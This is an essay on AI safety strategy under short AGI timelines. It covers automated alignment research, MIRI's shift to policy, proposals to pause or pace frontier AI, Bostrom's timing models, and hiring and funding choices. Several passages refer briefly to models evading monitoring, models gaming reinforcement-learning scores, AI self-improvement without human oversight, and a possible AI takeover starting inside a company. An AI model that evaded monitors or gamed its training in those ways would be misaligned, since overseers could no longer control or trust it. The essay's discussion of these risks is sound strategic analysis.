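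Capability research is ahead so far. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast concerns capabilities, and nobody has a similar estimate for alignment as a whole. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) leaves open whether AI can give alignment researchers the same help. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment.

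Capability researchers also get better feedback, because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training, but the more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Companies are also likely to give capability research more computing power.

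Theory could gain more than capability research in other ways. Proofs need no enormous training runs, so theorists would spend less time waiting for experiments. So few people work on alignment theory that even a modest amount of AI labour would be a large increase. AI can also relieve serial depth in a way that hiring can't. In the earlier example of a twenty-year programme, twelve years of work had to happen in sequence, and no number of extra people could shorten them. If AI researchers work *s* times as fast as people, and there are *n* times as many of them, the programme takes

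$$T = \frac{1}{s}\left(12 + \frac{8}{n}\right)\ \text{years}$$

Ten times as many researchers, each working four times as fast, would finish the research in 3.2 years. This estimate assumes that AI can do every step, including the conceptual ones, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it can prove theorems.

The 2026 experiments suggest that automation will help near-term safety research first, because monitors and training methods already have scores that an AI can try to improve. If a researcher is choosing between the two imaginary teams, the safeguard team's work becomes cheaper and faster, while the theory team still waits for good definitions. People may also soon be able to leave more of the well-defined work to AI and spend their time on problems that nobody has stated properly.

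Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but some unfinished theories will be far more useful than others. John Wentworth's natural latents already have a mathematical definition, so an AI could start proving theorems about them now, and people could judge whether the results bear on what AI systems learn. A programme that has no definitions yet would give an AI much less to work with, and it would depend on AI being good at finding definitions, the part of research where AI's record is weakest.

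## Slowing AI development to give research more time

If theorists can't finish their work before AGI arrives, even with AI doing much of it, delaying AGI could give them enough time. After years of trying to solve alignment, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to see delay as the best remaining hope.

### How MIRI gave up on finishing in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 its main work became agent foundations, its version of foundational research.

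In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research directions that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares reported that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI scaled back its alignment research and spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views.

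In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In autumn 2023 it had asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. The median answer was nine years, and one answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6.

MIRI had expected AGI fairly soon even before this, so short timelines don't fully explain the change. It had also become more hopeful about politics. In 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress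 towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. She wanted more technical work that regulators and AI companies could use, such as safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help provide the theory for it. This would have let some foundational researchers produce usable results much sooner.

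MIRI's agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. By the end of 2024, MIRI still supported some alignment research but was hiring for communications and technical governance. It had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". By 2026, researchers at Resolution were continuing MIRI's style of agent foundations research.

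Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has since made MIRI's position better known. According to Bostrom, the book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The proposed treaty has no time limit, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the delay mainly to make people more intelligent. At the time of the 2024 announcement, both thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability and should leave it to cognitively enhanced humans. One reader expected enhancement through embryo selection to take decades or generations, while another thought that editing known gene variants could already raise an embryo's eventual IQ by about 30 points. Even if the second reader is right, the children would need about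 twenty years to grow up before they could do research, so the ban would have to last for decades.

MIRI's history is weaker evidence for the argument against slow research than it first appears. In 2020 MIRI gave up on its main, engineering-heavy programme because the research wasn't going well, not because time had run out. One reader, who had argued with MIRI about strategy as early as 2011, thought it had been too confident then of solving alignment quickly and was now probably too confident that alignment was hard. A defender of the new strategy conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't think alignment would come too late.

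### What a delay does for research

A delay helps only if safety research gets further ahead during it. Suppose that it lasts *D* years, and that during this time safety research runs at a fraction *a* of its normal speed and capability research at a fraction *c*. The time that safety researchers gain on AGI is then

$$G = (a - c)\,D$$

If capability research stops completely for a period *D* and safety research continues as normal, safety researchers gain the whole of *D* as extra time. They gain nothing if safety research stops too, because both fields then resume in the same relative positions as before.

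Real pauses would probably fall between these cases. During a two-year ban on large training runs, for example, capability research might continue at half its usual speed because companies would keep improving their algorithms. Safety research might slow to 80% of its usual speed because researchers would have no new models to study. Safety researchers would then do 1.6 years' worth of work during one year's worth of capability progress, a gain of 0.6 years, or about seven months.

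It is also hard to stop capabilities research without stopping safety research, because much alignment work makes AI more capable, and a ban on large experiments would stop some safety experiments. Theorists would lose the least because they don't need large training runs.

The two imaginary teams show how long a delay would need to be. If the yearly chance of AGI is 20%, their work has the following expected values:

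| Time gained | Theory | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Two extra years guarantee that the monitor will be ready but barely help the theory. The theory overtakes the monitor only with about nine extra years, or three if its yearly chance of success were 10%.

### Irving's and Christiano's calls for a pause

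In his June 2026 interview with Reed, Geoffrey Irving said governments should slow AI development now, and ideally would have done so already. He described three levels of action:

- **Defences.** Any government can strengthen its defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and perhaps AI persuasion without waiting for others. This doesn't delay AGI.
- **A last-minute pause.** When a company is close to training a very dangerous model, it stops for "at least a few months" and moves resources from capabilities to safety.
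- **A treaty.** Several countries agree on a longer slowdown or pause. Irving did not say how long it should last.

He wants governments to try all three and see how far they get. He thinks fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow development substantially if they agreed.

A pause of a few months would be far too short to develop a new theory, but companies could use the time to adopt safety methods they already have and consider too expensive. Irving suggests they might accept algorithms that run two to ten times slower. A longer pause would leave time for the theoretical and experimental research he is starting at Resolution. He isn't very worried about the economic cost of a pause, because people have barely learned to use current models and could keep finding new uses for them for ten years.

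Paul Christiano's call in November was more urgent. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, speaking on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, wanted a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. That condition would determine both what research is needed and how long the pause lasts.

Such a pause suits research of unknown length, because it would not expire just before the work was finished. But someone has to judge when alignment is good enough, and companies that want to resume will have a strong reason to say it is. If Christiano is right that AI might take over within a year, a pause would also have to begin before governments could negotiate most kinds of treaty.

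### Pacing at Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading companies have proposed going more slowly without stopping. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

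The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder would use the extra time to improve operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. This is mostly near-term safety research. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries and finally to agreements with authoritarian governments.

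In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in November, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he proposed laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If alignment depends on a theory that nobody has yet, a year or two of careful work on current models may not be enough.

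The companies have already accepted some short delays. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons.

On 30 November OpenAI went further. *People must remain in control of the future*, an article by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The industry could raise these limits as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

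The details come from an essay that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published eight days earlier. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word or word fragment that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

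A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. The quantity in brackets is the pretraining loss, which researchers measure before reinforcement learning.

Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's example of such a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He did not define the milestone precisely or say who would check that a company had reached it. The delay could therefore last years, or there could be no delay if developers met the milestone before reaching the limit.

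Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

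| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

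Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level could have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that period. This is a good argument against basing a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that.

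Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This would directly slow the process that worries both companies most, AI improving itself without adequate human oversight, and give researchers time to study each model before it helped build the next.

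None of these proposals would last long if major competitors refused to take part. More than 1,100 AI workers have called on the United States to help pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump initially rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

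### What delay costs people now alive

In his 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence, Bostrom argues against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His first calculation considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the alternative is never building it, launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

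$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is how long to wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The columns below give the risk of launching immediately, and the entries give the best delay:

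| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, slow research is often a reason not to wait. If researchers can cut the risk by only 1% a year, people alive today are better off accepting even a 50% risk immediately, because too many would die before the research made much difference.

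That conclusion depends on risk falling smoothly, but foundational research might leave the risk unchanged for years and then remove most of it. Suppose a theory is certain to remove all the risk after fifteen years. With Bostrom's figures, waiting for it gives a life expectancy of about 975 years, so waiting is better if launching now carries a risk above about 30%. If his assumptions are right, even people who care only about those now alive could favour a fifteen-year pause, provided they were confident about both the theory and the pause.

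The model also overstates the cost of short delays. It has people dying at a constant rate of one in forty, or 2.5%, each year. But 170,000 deaths a day in a population of a little over eight billion is only about 0.75% a year. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and λ is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a death rate of 2.5% gives the eight-month delay in the table, while 0.75% gives about eleven years. The best delay is probably closer to eleven years, because the death rate among people now alive would take decades to reach 2.5%.

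Bostrom considers other factors that could shorten or lengthen the delay. A much better quality of life after superintelligence would favour an earlier launch, while giving less weight to the distant future would often favour a later one. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. He leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He notes his earlier finding that if they count too, even a very long delay could be best so long as it reduced the risk of extinction.

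### A short late pause or a long early one

Bostrom thinks the best plan would often be to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

In one of his scenarios, research cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year before AGI. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, then 25% a year for another year. The risk falls by about 48% in those 1.3 years, which would have taken more than twelve years at the earlier pace. After that, the rate returns to 5% a year. If the initial risk is 50% and AGI is five years away, the best policy in the model is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If planners could also bring AGI forward, the best policy would be to skip the five-year wait and then take the same pause.

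The case for a late pause depends on these rates, which are assumptions. A short late pause is better if developers can safely contain AGI, learn a lot from it quickly and persuade rivals to wait. A long early pause is better if the most important missing knowledge is theoretical, or if nobody would agree to stop once they had such a valuable system. Christiano's forecast is another reason to pause earlier, since a takeover could begin while the system was still inside a company.

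Bostrom's late pause would also do little for the theory team unless AI could complete most of the remaining theory within about a year. The pause is much better suited to testing and repairing a particular system. In his model with safety tests, developers launch sooner after repeated successes and wait longer after failures. This resembles OpenAI's idea of a milestone, and it similarly fails if the tests miss a model's bad behaviour or the company ignores the results.

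### How a pause can backfire

A pause that comes too early might use up the political support needed for a later one. If nothing bad happened, people could decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help more. Bostrom thinks that even a failed campaign for a pause could discredit those who warned of danger, if no catastrophe followed.

Research might also move to less careful companies, secret government projects or the military. Countries could secretly break an agreement, or come into conflict after accusing one another of cheating. Enforcing a long ban might require enough surveillance to make governments more authoritarian. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, and that people would never get the benefits of superintelligence.

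For safety research, the main danger of a ban on training is that chips and algorithms might keep improving while it is in force. Companies could then build much more powerful systems as soon as the ban ended, and people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker ones in between. A treaty meant to give safety researchers ten years would therefore have to restrict much more than large training runs. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better algorithms, although a wider ban would be harder to enforce.

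Calls for a pause could help research even if they fail. Bostrom notes that governments and donors might fund more safety work because they find that easier to accept than a pause.

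## Hiring, training and spending under short timelines

New money for safety research is of little use without researchers to hire, and training them can take years. The sooner an organisation expects AGI, the more reason it therefore has to hire people who can start at once instead of training beginners.

Suppose a newcomer needs three years of training and then works until AGI arrives. An experienced hire starts work immediately.

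| AGI arrives in | Newcomer works | Experienced hire works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 15 years | 12 years | 15 years |

The newcomer needs three years of training, which leaves one year of work if AGI arrives in four years and twelve if it arrives in fifteen. That is a quarter of the experienced hire's contribution in the first case and four-fifths in the second. If a senior researcher spends a fifth of each week teaching the newcomer during training, the teaching takes 0.6 working years and reduces the net gain to 0.4 years in the first case and 11.4 in the second.

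In practice the employer doesn't know the date. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, and we ignore retirement, the expected working years are

$$\text{experienced hire} = \frac{1}{h} \qquad \text{newcomer} = \frac{e^{-3h}}{h}$$

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the experienced hire can expect to work for 5 years before it arrives and the newcomer for 2.7. The median wait for AGI is about three and a half years, so an employer who planned only for the median would expect about six months of work from the newcomer and would probably skip the training. The newcomer's average of 2.7 years is almost six times as long because AGI might arrive much later than the median.

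Hiring an experienced researcher also helps the field less than it helps the employer, because someone who moves from one safety organisation to another adds hardly any working years to the field's total. Recruiting from outside the field adds many more, and most of those recruits need some training.

### What organisations changed

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours gave short timelines as its reason for changing strategy. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), wrote that leading companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now planned to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It also planned to do more headhunting, which suits short timelines because it finds people who are already qualified. In a review of its work to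 mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had restarted its headhunting programme and launched a video programme.

The current version of 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) refers to AGI "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the page gave 2030 until January 2026, and the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept the strategy, which is reasonable if the strategy is also the best one for AGI arriving in 2033. But the 2030 date had helped to justify a large change and turned out not to be essential to it.

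Coefficient Giving, Resolution's funder, also gives timelines as a reason. When it advertised for more than ten grantmakers and generalists in spring 2026, it told applicants that there were quite plausibly only a few years left to do an overwhelming amount of work (Coefficient Giving, 2026). One of the hiring teams was called Short Timelines Special Projects.

A related appeal in May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how shorter timelines had changed grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. Staff had been spending much of their time on proposals that people sent in. They now spent more of it deciding which organisations were missing, finding founders and helping them start quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so they closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

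The evidence about training programmes is less direct. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers through fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired almost nobody who needed much help. Short timelines would lead to the same behaviour in the training example, but the interviewees attributed theirs to the shortage of supervisors, which they would have faced even if AGI were thirty years away.

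Expectations about AI affected which skills employers wanted. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement who could direct AI systems. A newcomer who spends three years learning to run experiments might find that AI does the job by then, even without AGI. Training senior researchers could also become harder, since many people acquire judgement by running experiments for someone else.

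In 2026, MATS moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field (MATS, 2026). It said it was running more fellowships to expand capacity for research and training. Short timelines may have influenced both changes, but that is an inference.

The newest count of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, such as governance and advocacy. The same analyst's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so technical work had grown by about 26% a year and non-technical work by about 71%. A commenter on the analysis thought the total was much too low because dozens of organisations were missing from the list.

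Non-technical work may have grown faster because people lost confidence that research would finish in time, as MIRI did when it put policy first. But governments also became much more interested in AI over those three years, which created jobs regardless of anyone's timelines, and the count can't separate these causes.

### Doctorate or immediate work

Newcomers face the same choice as employers, except that they can often do other useful work immediately, such as operations or communications. Suppose a year of that work is worth half as much as a year of research after training. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, three years of training are worthwhile only if the median wait for AGI is longer than three years. If the immediate work is worth only a quarter as much, training is worthwhile if the median wait is longer than a year and a half. The date after which someone should stop preparing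 for a technical career therefore depends on what else they could do.

The dispute is sharpest over doctorates. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a researcher who left a German doctoral programme points out that a doctorate takes three to seven years, a long time if AGI may come soon. Most of the researcher's other objections have nothing to do with timelines: few academic papers influence what AI companies do, students often work alone and wait months for feedback, and universities lack the computing power and access to unpublished models that some research requires. The researcher accepts that a doctorate can be the best choice for someone who wants to develop research judgement or can't get a job in the field. One commenter replied that a doctorate is the easiest way for a beginner to get paid to do research, and that students can attend fellowships and training programmes at the same time.

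Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives to a PhD are usually much worse at training people to lead research. He does not recommend a PhD for most safety jobs. He thinks someone who wants to become very good at running experiments should join a strong team as an engineer.

Commenters on Gleave's post disagreed about whether anyone should wait five years if there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten. One said no, because transformative AI could also arrive in one year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario, so a doctorate could still be worthwhile if it made the later work good enough.

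How much a doctorate must improve a researcher's later work to be worthwhile depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a doctorate takes five years, during which the student's research is worth half as much as a working researcher's. With a constant yearly chance of AGI and even odds that it arrives within ten years, the graduate's later work must be about 1.2 times as valuable as it would have been without the doctorate. If the yearly chance is 20%, it must be about 1.9 times as valuable. Gleave's argument could easily justify a 20% improvement, but someone who expects AGI within three or four years needs a doctorate that nearly doubles the value of their work.

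*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that the decision should depend mostly on personal fit, since doctorates are so demanding that many people shouldn't do one regardless of timelines. It accepts that very short timelines count against a doctorate, because if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from systems like today's best, which are harder to study at a university. Very short timelines also weaken the case for doing a doctorate purely to build skills.

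A master's degree is shorter, but it can still take up the most important years. *Timelines to what?* starts from an estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then adjusts it for how much one person could influence them. After this adjustment, 44% of the weight falls before 2029, 24% on 2029 to 2032, 19% on 2033 to 2036 and 13% later. Its author, on leave from a master's programme, concludes that the degree is no longer worthwhile.

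A student who contributed nothing before 2029 would have to become almost 80% more effective afterwards to make up for the lost time. A one- or two-year degree is unlikely to do that for someone who already has a good job offer, but it might for someone who couldn't enter the field without it.

### Whether safety researchers should leave AI companies

Trained researchers also disagree about where to work. Geoffrey Irving told Reed in June 2026 that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. His main reason was that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at an institution with few. But he thought a mass departure would probably be bad.

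Under the logarithmic model in Cotton-Barratt's essay, adding a person to a team of 20 is worth five times as much as adding one to a team of 100, if the two teams' work is equally important. Irving thinks researchers overlook this because each focuses on a particular project that nobody else is pursuing. He wants them to see themselves as people who could advise a government on many subjects and whose employer would partly replace them if they left.

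He also said that at UK AISI he could work close to national security staff and policymakers, which he couldn't do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He said other governments also paid more attention to outside research, such as METR's, when a fellow government presented it alongside its own.

Some researchers would be much harder to replace than Irving's general argument implies. Safety staff inside a company can apply their methods directly and hear early about new problems. According to MATS, some of the work of building safety measures into released models can be studied only inside a company. Its interviewees also found that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs didn't understand how government works and could learn much of this only by working in government.

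That learning time matters more under short timelines. If a researcher needs six months to become useful in a new post and AGI arrives in two and a half years, learning the job uses up a fifth of the time left. The move could still be worthwhile with the fivefold advantage in the example, but hardly with a 10% advantage. Irving's advice is therefore most persuasive for people on large teams who already know something about policy. His nonprofit, Resolution, is also recruiting, so he has a stake in whether people follow that advice.

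### Spending now or saving

A funder who saves money can earn a return on it and learn more before spending it, but AGI might arrive first. If the investment grows by a fraction *g* each year, a dollar saved for *t* years has an expected value, measured in today's dollars of useful spending, of

$$(1+g)^t\, e^{-ht}$$

With a return of 8% and a 5% yearly chance of AGI, a dollar saved for two years is worth about $1.06. If the yearly chance is 20%, it is worth only 78 cents. Funders may still want to save some money, either because the best projects can use only a limited amount at once or to keep a reserve for an emergency.

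Coefficient Giving has decided to spend much faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of its work in both fields, reports that in 2024 the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

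Shorter timelines are one of Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for funding organisations sooner. The head of the programme had personally come to expect transformative AI sooner after seeing rapid progress in AI, the growth of AI companies' revenue and how useful AI had become in daily work. The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be big enough to use them well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money they receive now to be worth more than money arriving in two years. This second reason would apply even if AGI were far off, and the head of the programme thinks most of the work would be worth doing in that case too.

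Coefficient Giving also makes decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant supports theoretical work, so a funder with short timelines can still support foundational research.

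Other donors are also giving more. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Longview Philanthropy will increase its AI safety grants from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation will increase its grants from zero to $250 million. Funding is growing far faster than the number of researchers did between 2022 and 2025, which makes training researchers more valuable than it would be if the field were short of money.

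Funders are short of staff too. In its May appeal, Coefficient Giving warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker would usually leave millions of dollars unused for another year. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted this and named five established groups that could probably use another $10 million. The reply was that some such groups want other donors, that some of their extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that other groups were waiting for staff to review them.

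The queue is good evidence of a staff shortage, but the funder sets the standard and should lower it as AGI gets closer. With an 8% return and a 20% yearly chance of AGI, money kept for a year loses about 12% of its expected value. A grant that does 10% less good per dollar than next year's best option is therefore slightly better than waiting. But hurrying can lead to expensive mistakes. Another commenter thought the organisation's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and saw this as a reason for care.

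### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer calculated in October 2022 how quickly funders should spend. Their model treats all donors as one funder, who divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings. With their best guesses for the other inputs, the funder should spend roughly these shares of its capital each year up to 2030:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
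|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

At the time, donors were spending an estimated 3% at most. For a median timeline of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best spending schedule raised the chance of success by 39% compared with spending a constant 4%. For a median of 2050, the improvement was 12%.

The harder the safety problem is, the more reason a funder has to spend quickly if AGI is close, or to save if it is distant. The model's curve is S-shaped, so early progress on a hard problem achieves little. A funder with decades left can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long.

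The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend its remaining money. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in a final six months, the chance of success rises by 36%. In the model, this option also led to faster spending beforehand, which is slightly unexpected because it might seem to favour saving.

Cook and Corlouer warn that they model other people's research poorly, which matters most for late dates. They also warn that their figures for diminishing returns are guesses and stay fixed over time. Their model represents serial research only through costs that rise as the field advances. It has no chain of steps with a minimum length in years, so a funder can't use it to judge whether a theory that is slow to develop will be ready. It is a better guide to near-term safety research, which money can speed up more easily.

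In a second version of the model, a movement chooses between building up its abilities and using them. A commenter on Cook and Corlouer's post noticed that effort in this version peaked after the single most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether the model was wrong. The late peak doesn't necessarily mean that, because the most likely date can be much earlier than the median. On a lognormal timeline with a median of eight years and a σ of 1.0, the most likely date is just under three years away, but there is an 84% chance that AGI arrives later.

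Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much believing the wrong date would reduce a funder's chance of success. He compared a timeline with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. If a funder that was nearly certain of the later timeline switched to the earlier one and adjusted its spending to match, its chance of success would rise by about 40%, judged by its new beliefs. The opposite switch would raise it by about 20%. If safety is hard, however, a funder loses most by being wrongly confident that AGI is close, because it spends money it will need later.

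Moving less than ten percentage points of belief from one timeline to the other gained almost nothing, so funders don't need to revise their budgets every time a forecaster moves a median by a few months. But the change in Eli Lifland's forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026 was large enough to matter.

### If the expected date passes

A funder that spends 35% of its capital each year and earns 8% on the rest will have about a quarter of its original capital left after four years. A field that stops training newcomers can run out of people in a similar way, because today's senior researchers would have no successors and money can't quickly replace them.

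In the training example, if AGI arrives in two years, the three-year training is wasted and the teacher has lost 0.4 working years. If it arrives in fifteen, the field gains 11.4 working years. If all working years count equally, training is worthwhile with a 4% chance of the later date. But work before an early arrival probably does more good. If it does ten times as much, training is worthwhile only if the later date has at least about a 26% chance. Many people with short timelines would still give the later date that much of a chance, so most organisations should probably keep training some newcomers.

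Forethought advises researchers who can start now to plan for earlier dates than funders. It thinks outreach to school and college students is much less valuable if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. If the field cut this outreach, the damage would probably not show for years.

Exhaustion can appear much sooner. The mid-2025 forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI should stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still felt much the same in January 2028. Its author compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls too far. The post argued that alarm makes sense in a burning house, but that people can't keep it up for decades in a house that is slowly sinking. They become frightened and worn out, and may start to excuse deceit because the cause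 seems so urgent. The post also suggested that some of the fear comes from earlier emotional pain, though its author admitted this is hard to test.

Several people replied that 2028 was the wrong date. One said most of their acquaintances with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely and so would learn little from an uneventful 2027. Another expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived, and suggested 2032 or 2034 instead. A third pointed out that a quiet 2028 would provide evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but would provide hardly any about how dangerous it will be.

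These replies are partly out of date. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, so January 2028 is now a much fairer test of its forecast. That date is still a poor test of Toby Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038.

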